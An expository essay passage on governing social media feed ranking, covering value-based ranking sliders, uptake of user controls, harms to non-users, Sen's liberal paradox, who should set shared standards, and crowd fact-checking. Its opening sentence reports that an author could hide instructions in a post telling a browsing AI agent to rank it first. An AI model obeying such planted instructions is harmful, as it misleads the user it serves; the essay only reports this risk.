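Lazar and colleagues concede that an author could hide instructions in a post telling the agent to rank it first, and that no current language-model system is immune to such attacks. They also consider the objection that if agents do everyone's browsing, people may lose sight of what others enjoy, which partly shapes their own tastes. They admit that there is no easy way to reduce the effort of instructing an agent beyond careful design.

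### Ranking a feed by values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can build a feed around their values. It used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

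The language model GPT-4o scored every post from 0 to 6 on each value. Users weight each value from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more), and a post's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the user's weight for that value. Suppose someone sets caring to 1 and achievement to −0.5. A post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for achievement gets 4 − 1 = 3. A post that scores 5 for caring and 6 for achievement gets 5 − 3 = 2 and appears lower, even though it expresses more caring.

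In the first experiment, 141 Americans filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers then ranked posts from each person's X feed by one of that person's top four values and showed the result next to X's ranking, without labels. Participants had to say which feed contained more of the value. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 89.7% for caring but 47.1%, no better than chance, for interpersonal conformity, which means not upsetting others.

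In the second experiment, 250 people could adjust between one and all 19 sliders, depending on their group. Those who changed one slider later recognised their own feed 72.6% of the time. The rate fell to 61.5% among those who changed more than one, but it didn't keep falling as the number of sliders rose. A user with several values can therefore steer the feed, but often can't tell that it reflects their choices.

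Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also compared X's order with 188 re-ranked feeds from the 47 people who could use every slider. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.06, which means that, leaving ties aside, the two rankings put a pair of posts in the same order only 53% of the time. The original feeds were strongest on pleasure and novelty, while the re-ranked ones gave a larger boost to concern for other people.

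Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see. The low correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because ranking posts by almost anything unrelated to engagement, such as their length, would also give a correlation near zero. The experiments also tested only whether people could recognise their feeds, not whether they would rather read them.

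The sliders also leave some judgments shared. Each user sets the weight for tolerance, but the same GPT-4o labels determine which posts count as tolerant for everyone. Those labels were slightly closer to the average human rating than a typical individual's were, which also means that people disagree about which posts are tolerant. Two users with identical settings may therefore want different feeds, and they can't use the sliders to express that difference. MySky's score for constructive posts has the same problem.

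### How many people use the controls?

Few users seem to take up these options, though the evidence is patchy. Quelle and Bovet (2024) found that 139,033 of about five million Bluesky users, or less than 3%, had liked any custom feed by May 2024. This figure probably understates use, because people can add a feed without liking it and Bluesky keeps those additions private.

Zhou and colleagues counted 88,302 custom feeds in January 2026. Only 49,069 of them had any likes, half of those had three or fewer, and 121 had more than 1,000. A small feed can still be useful to its readers. *Paper Skygest*, which recommends academic papers, averaged 1,029 users a day in 2025. But as Zhou and colleagues finished their study, "For You" became the most-liked custom feed on Bluesky, and it personalises posts for its readers much as a big platform does.

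MySky has more than 60,000 daily users, which is a lot for an independent feed, but its makers haven't said how many of them move the sliders. On larger platforms, only a small minority use the controls, according to Lazar and colleagues. The *Compass* trial on YouTube Shorts suggests one reason, since people hardly ever revised their preferences unless the system prompted them.

The controls may still be worth having even though few people use them, just as the possibility of leaving restrains banks even though most people never change theirs. But with such low use, whoever sets the default will choose the ranking for most users. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, present MySky as an answer to the power of default settings, but MySky also needs defaults. Setting engagement and constructiveness equal by default is a collective decision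 for everyone who leaves the sliders alone.

### What one person's feed does to other people

Even if everyone used the controls well, the comparison with choosing a book would still be misleading, because what people see affects how they treat others.

Health is the clearest example. A person with measles infects roughly 15 others if nobody is immune, so an outbreak dies out only when more than 14 in every 15 people are immune, or about 93%. Suppose 950 people in a town of 1,000 would normally be immune through vaccination. If false videos persuade 30 of them not to get vaccinated, only 920 are immune and measles can spread. Some of those who catch it will be babies too young for the vaccine, whose parents never saw the videos.

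Voting is similar, since someone who believes a false story about a candidate helps choose a government for everyone. Harassment victims' own settings offer them little protection. A woman can hide every post that mocks her, but that won't stop strangers who enjoy such posts from writing to her employer.

Users' choices also affect what there is to choose from. Creators shape their posts to do well under the dominant ranking, and Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that this makes content more similar. If most people pick a feed that rewards outrage, fewer people will find it worthwhile to write calm local reporting, and even a reader who sets every slider to favour it will find little. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues saw a small version of this problem, where turning up the achievement slider had no effect if no posts in a user's pool expressed achievement.

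The size of these effects is less certain. Lazar and colleagues list harassment, false information and manipulation among the harms of online life, but say the evidence that recommenders cause them is mixed. The Facebook and Instagram experiments with chronological feeds are one reason for doubt. Still, the case for a shared standard holds even if only some choices harm other people more than they benefit the chooser, as with the measles videos.

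Some advocates of user control accept this. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can turn a value up or down, for example by keeping how common it is in each feed within a range based on what the whole population sees. Lazar and colleagues would let agents take account of risks to society as well as their users' wishes. Both proposals leave users a wide choice, but someone has to set the range or decide what counts as a risk.

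### Sen's paradox

If one person's feed affects others, it seems that others should have some say in it. But people also have views about their neighbours' reading that are none of their business. Amartya Sen showed how hard it is to satisfy such views and protect individual choice at the same time. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), he considers a rule for ranking social outcomes that meets three conditions:

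- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works whatever preferences people happen to have.
- **The Pareto principle.** If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- **Minimal liberty.** At least two people each have some private matter on which their own preference settles the ranking. Sen's examples include the colour of your walls and whether you sleep on your back or your belly.

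No rule can meet all three, though each looks modest. Sen's proof uses two people, a prude and a lewd reader, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once considered scandalous. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd reader enjoy it. The lewd reader would like to read it, but would rather see the prude forced to.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
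|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | the prude reads it | the lewd man reads it |
| Lewd reader | the prude reads it | the lewd man reads it | nobody reads it |

The contradiction takes three steps:

1. Compare "nobody reads it" with "the prude reads it". The only difference is what the prude reads, so by minimal liberty his preference decides, and "nobody" ranks above "the prude".
2. Compare "the lewd man reads it" with "nobody reads it". This is the lewd man's private matter, so "the lewd man" ranks above "nobody".
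3. Compare "the prude reads it" with "the lewd man reads it". Both men prefer the former, so by the Pareto principle "the prude" ranks above "the lewd man".

Together these give the ranking nobody > the prude > the lewd man > nobody. It is circular, so whichever outcome society picks, another ranks above it.

If the book becomes an explicit television series and both men have full control of their feeds, the lewd man watches the series and the prude doesn't. Yet both would prefer the prude to watch it instead. Individual choice can therefore produce a result that everyone likes less than some alternative.

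The two men could make a deal in which the prude reads the book and the lewd man doesn't. Sen later replied that someone would have to check that the prude was really reading, and such policing would threaten liberty. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people lose a right when using it would lead to a result they like less. If the prude refuses the book, the lewd man gets it, which the prude likes even less than reading it himself. Under Gibbard's rule, the prude therefore loses his right to refuse, and he reads it. This removes the circle, but it takes away the prude's freedom to choose what he reads, which the right was meant to protect.

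Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Sen's theorem to AI models that learn from many people's ratings. He concludes that no democratic method can respect the private preferences of more than one rater. This overstates Sen's result, which is that no rule works for *every* possible set of preferences. Many sets of preferences cause no conflict.

Suppose each man cares only about what he reads himself. The lewd man's choice puts "the lewd man" above "nobody", and the prude's choice puts "nobody" above "the prude". Both men now prefer "the lewd man" to "the prude", so the Pareto principle is consistent with their rights. The order is the lewd man > nobody > the prude, with no circle. The circle arose earlier because each man cared about what the other read.

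According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung proved that the conflict can still arise when the theory allows for people describing the same thing differently, as when one person calls a series obscene and another calls it art. Some had hoped that allowing for this would ease the conflict.

### Which preferences about other people's feeds should count?

If meddling preferences cause the paradox, ignoring them would remove it, but this would also mean ignoring the wish to keep measles falsehoods out of other people's feeds. A good filter would distinguish that wish from the wish to keep a particular religion out of those feeds, though both are preferences about what others see.

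In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished *personal preferences*, about what we get ourselves, from *external preferences*, about what others get. He argued that counting external preferences gives some people more than their share of influence. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim support the pool because they admire swimmers. The swimmers then benefit from those people's preferences as well as their own. Similarly, people who would never watch a sermon could outvote the believers who want to see it.

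Dworkin's test excludes both wishes as stated. The opponent of lies can rephrase hers as a desire not to catch measles, which is about her own life and rests only on fear of the disease. The opponent of the religion can try the same by saying that he wants to live in a town without its followers. Dworkin anticipated this move when he discussed white students who want white classmates. He held that such a preference is personal in form but depends on an external one, because it rests on contempt for black people.

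The test therefore separates the two cases, but only by looking at effects on the person who objects. It gives no weight to a wish that strangers not be fooled by a fake cancer cure, or that other people's children not see instructions for suicide, because the person with the wish loses nothing. The children's own interests still count, so such content need not stay up, but other people's concern for them adds nothing. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that counting such concern isn't double counting, because each person's wish counts once, and that ignoring the wishes of those who care about others denies them an equal say.

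In a 1977 essay, the economist John Harsanyi judged preferences by their motive and excluded antisocial ones, such as those arising from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that the reason to satisfy people's preferences is goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't require helping him to hurt another. Harsanyi handles the wish about lies better than Dworkin does, because someone who wants strangers to avoid a fake cure is acting out of goodwill, so her wish counts in full.

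People have different motives for wanting a religion kept out of sight. A man who wants this because he despises its followers fails Harsanyi's test, but a woman who sincerely believes that the religion leads people to damnation passes. She wants to save them, and sees herself as doing the same thing as the opponent of the fake cure. Harsanyi also set aside preferences that rest on factual mistakes, but to exclude hers on that ground, a platform would have to decide whether the religion does lead to damnation. Platforms also can't see motives, because a report from someone who hates a preacher looks the same as one from someone who worries about the audience.

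The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering *laundering preferences* in a 1986 essay of that name. He argued that we satisfy people's preferences because we respect people, so we have no reason to satisfy a preference that shows contempt for them. He also thought that people filter out many such preferences themselves when they have to defend their wishes in public, because reasons like "I can't stand those people" don't persuade others. A platform could apply this by asking for a reason with each complaint and counting only reasons that it could give to the people on the other side.

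Even a video's fans can examine the objection that it falsely claims a herb cures cancer, but believers could not accept "their god is false" as a reason without first giving up their religion. Goodin's approach therefore separates the two wishes more cleanly than a test of motive does, and it still counts concern for strangers. Its weakness is that people learn which reasons work. Someone who wants a religion hidden will soon report its sermons as "harmful to children" or "misinformation", and may well believe it.

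An atheist may consider a whole religion a lie, and then the two wishes are the same. A platform can still treat a post's claims separately. If a preacher says that God hears prayers and that diabetics who pray can stop taking insulin, the platform can apply a shared standard to the insulin claim, as it would if a wellness influencer made it, and leave the claim about God to each user's own settings.

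## Who should have a say in a shared standard of quality?

If a platform holds every claim about insulin to one standard of accuracy, someone has to set that standard. Someone also has to set the weight that X gives a reply in every user's feed. Who should have standing, meaning whose views should count when a platform sets such a target?

### The candidates

Platform owners already have a claim to a say, because they pay for the servers and are legally responsible for what they run. They can also settle disputes quickly. Newspaper owners have long chosen their editors, and a reader who dislikes the result can buy another paper. Leaving a platform is harder when all of one's friends and customers use it. Most owners also earn money from engagement, which gives them a reason to define quality as whatever keeps people watching.

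Creators know their craft, and a change in ranking can cost them their income. But the philosopher Laura Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?* (2024), notes that a university's hiring decision deeply affects the applicants, and that it would be absurd to give them a vote on it. Creators are in a similar position when a platform ranks their work.

Active users put in effort and see a lot of content, but they are self-selected. Counting all users equally would include people who read without reacting, though the platform would have to ask them for their views. Neither group includes people harmed by what others watch, such as parents whose baby catches measles because strangers watched false videos about vaccines. A government can speak for these people, and in a democracy they can vote it out if it doesn't, but governments also have an interest in what people read about them. Experts have a claim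 to a say on questions of fact, such as what happens to a diabetic who stops taking insulin.

Proposals for reform differ in how much say they give each of these groups. The Loop's *The democratic purpose of social media* describes three models, in which public agencies could regulate private platforms more strongly, the state could fund its own platforms, or society could own the platforms and give users a part in running them. Kettemann and Schulz (2023), in *How to Integrate Public Values into Private Orders*, discuss bodies of experts or selected user representatives, and ask who could speak for both users and the public at large. Users and the wider public can want different things, since some users enjoy false videos.

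### The all-affected principle and the boundary problem

The parents' claim rests on the *all-affected principle*. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, traces the idea back at least to the Justinian Code of Roman law, which held that "what touches all must be approved by all". In its modern form, the principle gives people influence over the decisions that affect them, and on some versions more influence the more they are affected.

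Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives the example of the Barsebäck nuclear power plant on the south coast of Sweden, just across the water from Copenhagen. Sweden's elected parliament controlled where it was built, but the Danes would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident. Like the Danes, most people affected by a platform based in California have no say in the decisions made about it.

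The principle is one answer to the *boundary problem*, the question of which group should make a given decision democratically. A vote can't settle this, since even a vote on who may vote needs a first set of voters. The political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory cannot solve the problem, but Arrhenius is more optimistic. He distinguishes democracy as a method, such as holding elections within a country, from democracy as an ideal of fairly distributed power. He argues that the ideal can determine who belongs to the group even though the method can't, and he thinks the all-affected principle is a promising way to spell out that ideal. On this view, national borders are only a rule of thumb for who should decide, and a poor one for issues that cross them.

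If the principle is that people affected by a decision should have a say in it, then who gets a say on a platform depends on the decision, not on who has an account. A rule about posts on a Kenyan election mainly affects Kenyans, including those who never open the app. A rule about insulin claims affects diabetics everywhere, and the weight given to replies in ranking affects almost every user. A single worldwide electorate would be wrong for many of these decisions. Arrhenius points out that democracies already approximate the principle by leaving some issues to local councils and others to regions or states.

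It is harder to say which effects count. Arrhenius holds that a man should have no power over what his neighbour reads, even if it makes him miserable. External preferences like his therefore have to be filtered before the principle can be applied. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* adds that the principle excludes people as well as including them, and that if a say depends on interests, it is not obvious that everyone's say should be equal. A platform that weighted people by their stakes would have to measure those stakes, and people would have an incentive to exaggerate them.

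Some theorists prefer the *all-subjected principle*, which gives a say to everyone the rules bind. On a platform, that seems to mean account holders, so it would leave out the parents in the measles example. But Arrhenius notes that South Africa's laws in a sense bind everyone on earth, since anyone who went there and broke them could face prosecution. A platform's rules would likewise bind anyone who opened an account.

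Valentini argues that no single principle settles who should have a say in every case. Being affected by a decision often gives people a claim to have their interests considered, but not a claim to decide. For example, a woman choosing whom to marry should be sensitive to the suitors she rejects, but they don't get a vote. Valentini, an Italian living in Britain during the Brexit referendum, minded being excluded from it more than from the 2016 American presidential election, even though she thought the election affected her more. She says this is because Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, and seemed to be changing the terms on which they had moved there. Creators can make a similar complaint if a platform suddenly drops the ranking they built a business on. That is a reason to notify and consult them, but it doesn't entitle them to set the standard.

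Valentini's approach suits platforms best, because nobody could hold an election among everyone a post might affect. The parents don't need to vote on ranking weights, but whoever sets the weights should have to consider the risk to the baby, and someone independent should be able to check that they did.

### Standing by default

In practice, platforms mostly count the judgments of whoever chooses to take part. The clearest figures on who does come from Community Notes, X's programme in which volunteers write notes adding context to posts they think are misleading and rate one another's notes. X shows a note to everyone if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

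*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that about 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one note by June 2026. Some 605,000 were active in a given month, but only about 40,000 of them wrote notes. Since 2024, the top 1% of note writers have written 36% of the notes that the system classed as helpful. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that by March 2025 the median rater had rated 29 notes and the average rater 117.5, a gap that means a minority of raters supplies most of the ratings.

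Measured support can depend heavily on whether each person or each rating counts equally. Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, and 900 of them rate one piece of local reporting a month, while the other 100 rate thirty each. The occasional raters give favourable ratings 80% of the time, and the frequent raters 20% of the time. If each person counts equally, support for local reporting is 74%. If each rating counts equally, the frequent raters supply 3,000 of the 3,900 ratings and support falls to 34%.

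The platform could correct this by giving each person the same total weight, but people who never rate would still have no say. It could also give more weight to groups that are underrepresented among raters. If women are half of all users but 30% of raters, each woman's rating would count 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67 times, and each man's 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71 times. This reweighting works only for traits the platform knows about. Community Notes contributors are volunteers, and X publishes no information about their demographics or politics. Within the European Union, the number of contributors in each country closely follows the number of active users, so no single member state dominates. But volunteers may also differ from other users in ways that no census records, such as how much they enjoy correcting people.

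Entry rules further limit who has a say. To write notes, a contributor must first rate at least five notes in a way that matches the system's eventual decision. This rewards careful raters but makes it harder for people who regularly disagree with the outcome to take part. Tournesol, a site where volunteers compare videos, gives more voting power to accounts that others vouch for. Age limits also exclude many people, since about a quarter of humanity is under 15, as Baum notes.

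Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of choosing different raters in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models and score the replies. They simulated letting one group choose its favourite model for everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that others disliked, and groups made up only of men or only of white people tended to leave people outside the group worse off.

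Average satisfaction can't settle who should have a say. In the American data, choosing a model by asking 100 white people gave the population a better average result than asking a representative 100, but it left non-white participants worse off. This is probably because a group drawn only from the majority identifies the majority's favourite more reliably. Even the most popular model was American participants' first choice only 45% of the time, although they compared at most four models at once.

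### How far do societies differ?

Kirk and colleagues also found that the ranking of models changed from region to region. One model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places in Africa. Some of this variation may be chance, because random groups of 100 people produced quite different rankings. All the participants spoke English, and they were more often white, Western and educated than people worldwide.

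*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used larger and more representative samples, with 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four chatbot replies to everyday requests, such as advice on talking to one's mother. For most requests, the replies differed in how traditional or secular they were, or in how much they stressed security or self-expression. People within each country disagreed widely, but the overall pattern was much the same in all five. The researchers suspect this is because the requests were so ordinary. In the World Values Survey, the source of these two dimensions, countries do differ on questions about God, abortion and national pride.

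The researchers also found that people can take part without having any influence. When 21 language models each produced four replies to a request, the four included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Someone who wanted a traditional reply usually had to choose among replies she didn't want. When they built Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, the researchers therefore asked models for deliberately varied replies. Feeds have the same limitation, because raters can only judge posts that someone has written.

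Both studies concern chatbots, whereas Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined judgments about posts. Community Notes calculates an axis of disagreement from ratings alone. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether this axis, which X developed in the United States, matches political divisions in 13 countries. They estimated each account's politics from the members of parliament it followed. Given two notes from opposite ends of the axis, they could tell which was which about 81% of the time from the politics of the accounts whose posts the notes were attached to, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure ranged from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland.

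In the United States the axis follows left and right, while in Japan and Brazil it also reflects attitudes towards elites. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, conclude that the worldwide ratings need a second axis, which they interpret as trust in institutions. A shared procedure can therefore learn much of a country's own main division, which is better than imposing American categories on it. These findings don't show that people in different countries mean the same thing when they call a note helpful, and the 13 countries include neither India nor any African country.

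### What Chinese and European law require

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Article 6 requires companies to uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting content. Article 11 requires them to feature content that fits those values on home pages, trending lists, pop-up windows and other prominent places. The rules don't define mainstream values, so the authorities decide what they are, and citizens have a say only through a state they can't vote out.

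The same rules give individual users some control. Under Article 17, companies must offer either recommendations that don't use personal characteristics or an easy way to turn recommendations off. Companies must also let users choose or delete the tags that describe them.

The EU's Digital Services Act, also from 2022, sets rules for recommender systems without listing values that feeds must promote. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems, why some matter more than others, and how users can change them. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to also offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. Under Articles 34 and 35, these platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children.

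The duty on systemic risk protects people who don't use the platform, such as the parents in the measles example. The company makes the first assessment, and auditors and regulators check it. The Act's preamble says that companies should, where appropriate, involve representatives of users and other groups the service may affect. These representatives would be consulted, but the company would still choose the ranking weights. The duty also covers only risks within the EU, so a Kenyan harmed by the same ranking is in the same position as the Danes near Barsebäck.

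Both laws therefore let users opt out of some personalisation, but neither gives them a vote on the default. They differ mainly in who defines a good feed. In China the state defines it directly, while in the EU the company does, within limits that elected lawmakers set.

### One standard or many?

If societies disagree, each could have its own standard. Suppose countries A and B have 1,000 users each, and a platform must decide whether to allow satire about religion in its list of trending stories. In A, 700 users want to allow it, and in B, 400 do.

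| Rule | List in A | List in B | People who get what they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for both countries | satire | satire | 700 + 400 = 1,100 |
| One vote in each country | satire | no satire | 700 + 600 = 1,300 |

National standards satisfy 200 more people overall. But 400 people in B lose material they would have had under the global rule, and they may be religious dissenters with few other places to find it. A global standard can protect a local minority, although it can also let large countries outvote small ones every time.

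National standards also leave most disagreement unresolved. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, combined surveys of 1.14 million people. Differences between countries explained 24% of the variation in views on social issues, 12% on economic issues and 42% on commitment to democracy, the highest share. Israel and South Korea have almost the same average position on social issues, but Israeli opinion is more than two and a half times as spread out. A standard set at the national average would therefore suit a far smaller share of Israelis than of South Koreans. The percentages are only a rough guide because the surveys measured political attitudes, not judgments of information, and a question may mean different things in different countries.

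Communities that people choose to join could fit their members better than countries do. The 400 dissenters in B could form one with like-minded people in A. Each community would still have its own minority, and people can leave an online group more easily than they can leave a village where everyone reads the same group. The case for local standards is strongest for custom and taste, where people who disagree can go elsewhere. It is weakest when the harm reaches outsiders, as with measles, or when a local majority would use the standard to silence people who live among it.

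### Changing who counts

Anyone who can change whose judgments count can change the result without persuading anyone. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) surveys the ways to do this. Suppose 100 raters support a standard by 55 to 45. If the platform then ignores raters with fewer than ten ratings, and this excludes 15 supporters and no opponents, the standard loses by 40 to 45.

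Baum's most extreme case is an AI system designed to follow the values of everyone alive, which would give a ruthless country a reason to kill people who disagree with it. Milder ways to exclude rivals include discouraging them from voting or telling them the wrong day to vote. If AI systems had standing, meaning that their values counted too, someone could win by making copies of one. Fake accounts run by a language model can have much the same effect on a rating site, even if nobody has agreed to give AI systems standing.

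Baum uses "manipulation" for any action that shifts the result in the direction the person acting wants, so not all of it is bad. The campaign for women's suffrage changed whose views counted, and a platform also does this when it recruits raters from groups that seldom volunteer. To tell good changes from bad ones, people need an ethical standard that doesn't come from the vote, because the dispute is about who should vote.

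Designers can also choose who has a say in order to get the answer they prefer. There are reasonable arguments for counting active users, all users or everyone affected, so designers can defend whichever group they choose on principle. Platforms are well placed to do this because they hold the ratings and can calculate the result for each group before choosing one.

A platform could make this harder by announcing whose ratings will count before it collects them, and by letting outsiders repeat the calculation. X publishes the code and ratings behind Community Notes, so researchers can repeat its calculation, but X can still change who may take part. Choosing raters by lot would also help, because campaigners can't volunteer for a random sample, though someone would still have to decide who is eligible for the draw.

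## Is the quality of information a matter of preference or of fact?

The quality of information is partly a matter of preference and partly a matter of fact, and the two call for different ways of combining people's judgments. Choosing raters at random is a good way to learn what a population cares about, but it seems a worse way to learn whether prayer can replace insulin for diabetics, because the answer doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

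### Two kinds of question in one rating

An article might claim that a city's tap water contains too much lead. Whether the water exceeds the legal limit is a matter of fact, and so is whether the article links to the test results. Everyone in the city could agree about the lead and still be wrong. Whether the article is important, or worth an hour of someone's time, also depends on what people value. A father of small children and a man who is moving away next week can disagree about that without either being mistaken.

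The best way to combine ratings on the factual question is the one that gets the right answer most often, which is a reason to give more weight to people who know about water. On the evaluative question, there may be nothing to get right apart from what people care about, so the combined result should represent them fairly. Suppose 60% of users think local politics matters more than sport and 40% think the opposite. If one side were mistaken, the platform could find out which and ignore it, but if they value different things, the 40% have a claim to some of the ranking.

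Some philosophers hold that value judgments can be true or false too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* treats the existence of moral facts as controversial, and the existence of facts about taste as more so. Even if such facts exist, a platform couldn't easily use them. It can check people's judgments about lead against later laboratory results, but it can't test who is good at judging importance without already assuming a view of what is important.

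Much of what people share makes no factual claim. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, began with 796 links from Facebook, which had used software to find posts that were viral, about civic or health topics, or likely to be misleading. They dropped 299, more than a third, because neither the headline nor the opening sentence made a factual claim that anyone could check.

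### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority on factual questions comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published it in 1785. He assumed three things:

- There are two possible answers, and one is correct however people vote.
- Each voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half.
- The voters are independent, so learning that one of them is right tells us nothing about the others.

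Under these conditions, the majority of an odd number of voters becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each of *n* voters is right with probability *p*, that chance is the sum of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. For three raters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time.

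| Number of raters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

Each vote is like a toss of a coin weighted towards the truth. Even if the weighting is slight, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of votes grows. The last column shows the reverse. If people are slightly more likely to be wrong than right about a medical claim, asking more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

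### When raters share a mistake

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Secret ballots stop raters from copying one another, but raters can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts. For example, a doctored photograph that fools one rater will probably fool others.

Suppose the available evidence favours the right answer for three-quarters of posts, and each rater is right about those posts 70% of the time. For the other quarter, the evidence is misleading, and each rater is right only 30% of the time. Each rater is still right 60% of the time overall, as in the table. But a majority of 101 raters will be right about nearly all of the first group and wrong about nearly all of the second, so it is right 75% of the time instead of 98%. Eleven raters reach 71%, and a million wouldn't get past 75%. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann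 proved a general version of this result in 2013. In their theorem, a very large crowd's chance of being right is the chance that the evidence favours the right answer, plus half the chance that it favours neither answer.

A platform can reduce some of a crowd's shared bias by balancing the crowd by party. If Democrats and Republicans lean equally far in opposite directions, their errors tend to cancel. Balancing by party doesn't address errors both parties share, or divisions that cut across party. If the second axis that Andreou and Sirivianos found in Community Notes reflects trust in institutions, a crowd with equal numbers from each party could still contain far too many people who distrust health agencies.

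Using language models as raters makes the problem worse. A hundred and one copies of one model share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, so their majority vote may be hardly more reliable than a single copy. Mixing models from different companies helps only to the extent that their errors differ.

### How well do laypeople judge the news?

The theorem can't tell us how often real raters are right. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an early test in 2019. In two surveys, about 2,000 Americans rated their trust in 60 news sources, which included mainstream outlets, "hyperpartisan" sites such as Breitbart and Daily Kos, and sites that publish fabricated stories. MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* gives average ratings from one of the surveys, on a scale from 1 to 5:

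| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlets | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Fox News | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Hyperpartisan sites | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fake news sites | 1.9 | 1.7 |

When Pennycook and Rand gave the two parties equal weight, the crowd's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of eight professional fact-checkers (1 would be a perfect correlation). But according to passages from the paper quoted by Nieman Lab, most of this agreement came from the crowd and the fact-checkers both giving the worst sites very low scores. They disagreed much more about mainstream outlets. A crowd like this can help a platform demote fabricated news, but it is less suited to deciding which serious newspaper is best.

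The crowd's accuracy depended heavily on who the raters were. In 2018 Facebook planned to count trust ratings only from people who knew the source. In the surveys, this restriction made the crowd far less accurate, because most people who know a fake news site like it.

Trust in an outlet is also a crude guide to any one article. Allen and colleagues therefore asked 1,128 Americans to judge individual articles, using 207 of the Facebook links that contained a factual claim. Each person saw only the headline and opening sentence of 20 articles and rated each article on seven scales, such as whether the event happened and whether the writing was unbiased, taking about 36 seconds per article. Three professional fact-checkers read every article in full and researched its claims.

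The three professionals often disagreed. They all gave the same verdict, such as "true" or "misleading", on only 49% of articles, and their accuracy scores correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. A politically balanced crowd of eight laypeople who could see the publisher's name reached a correlation of 0.58 with the professionals' average score, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 people, the correlation rose to 0.66. This comparison favours the crowd somewhat, because an average of three experts contains less random error than any one expert's score and is easier to match.

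Given one article that most of the fact-checkers had called true and one that they hadn't, a crowd of 26 laypeople scored the true one higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, and under 80% for the others. Individual laypeople often got articles wrong, so the accuracy came from combining their ratings, much as Condorcet's theorem predicts. At the rates Allen and colleagues paid, ten ratings of an article cost about 90 cents.

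These results come from a country with two parties of similar size. Where one ethnic or religious group greatly outnumbers another, false claims about the minority could be judged true on average because the majority believes them. Allen and colleagues raise this danger, and also note that both crowds and professionals might do worse on fast-moving news.

### What changes when volunteers pick the posts

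Allen's participants rated articles the researchers assigned to them, whereas volunteers on Community Notes choose what to evaluate. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied the programme's early version, Birdwatch, in 2022 and found that contributors' politics strongly influenced their judgments. Contributors were more likely to challenge posts from the other side and to find notes by their own side helpful. A "helpful" rating therefore reflects the rater as well as the note, and ratings alone can't in general separate the two.

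More recent work suggests that raters respond to evidence as well as to party. According to a 2025 study by Solovev and Pröllochs, cited by Andreou and Sirivianos, the odds that a rater finds a note helpful are 2.33 times higher if the note links to an outside source. The study also found that raters think less of notes that link to highly biased sources on either side.

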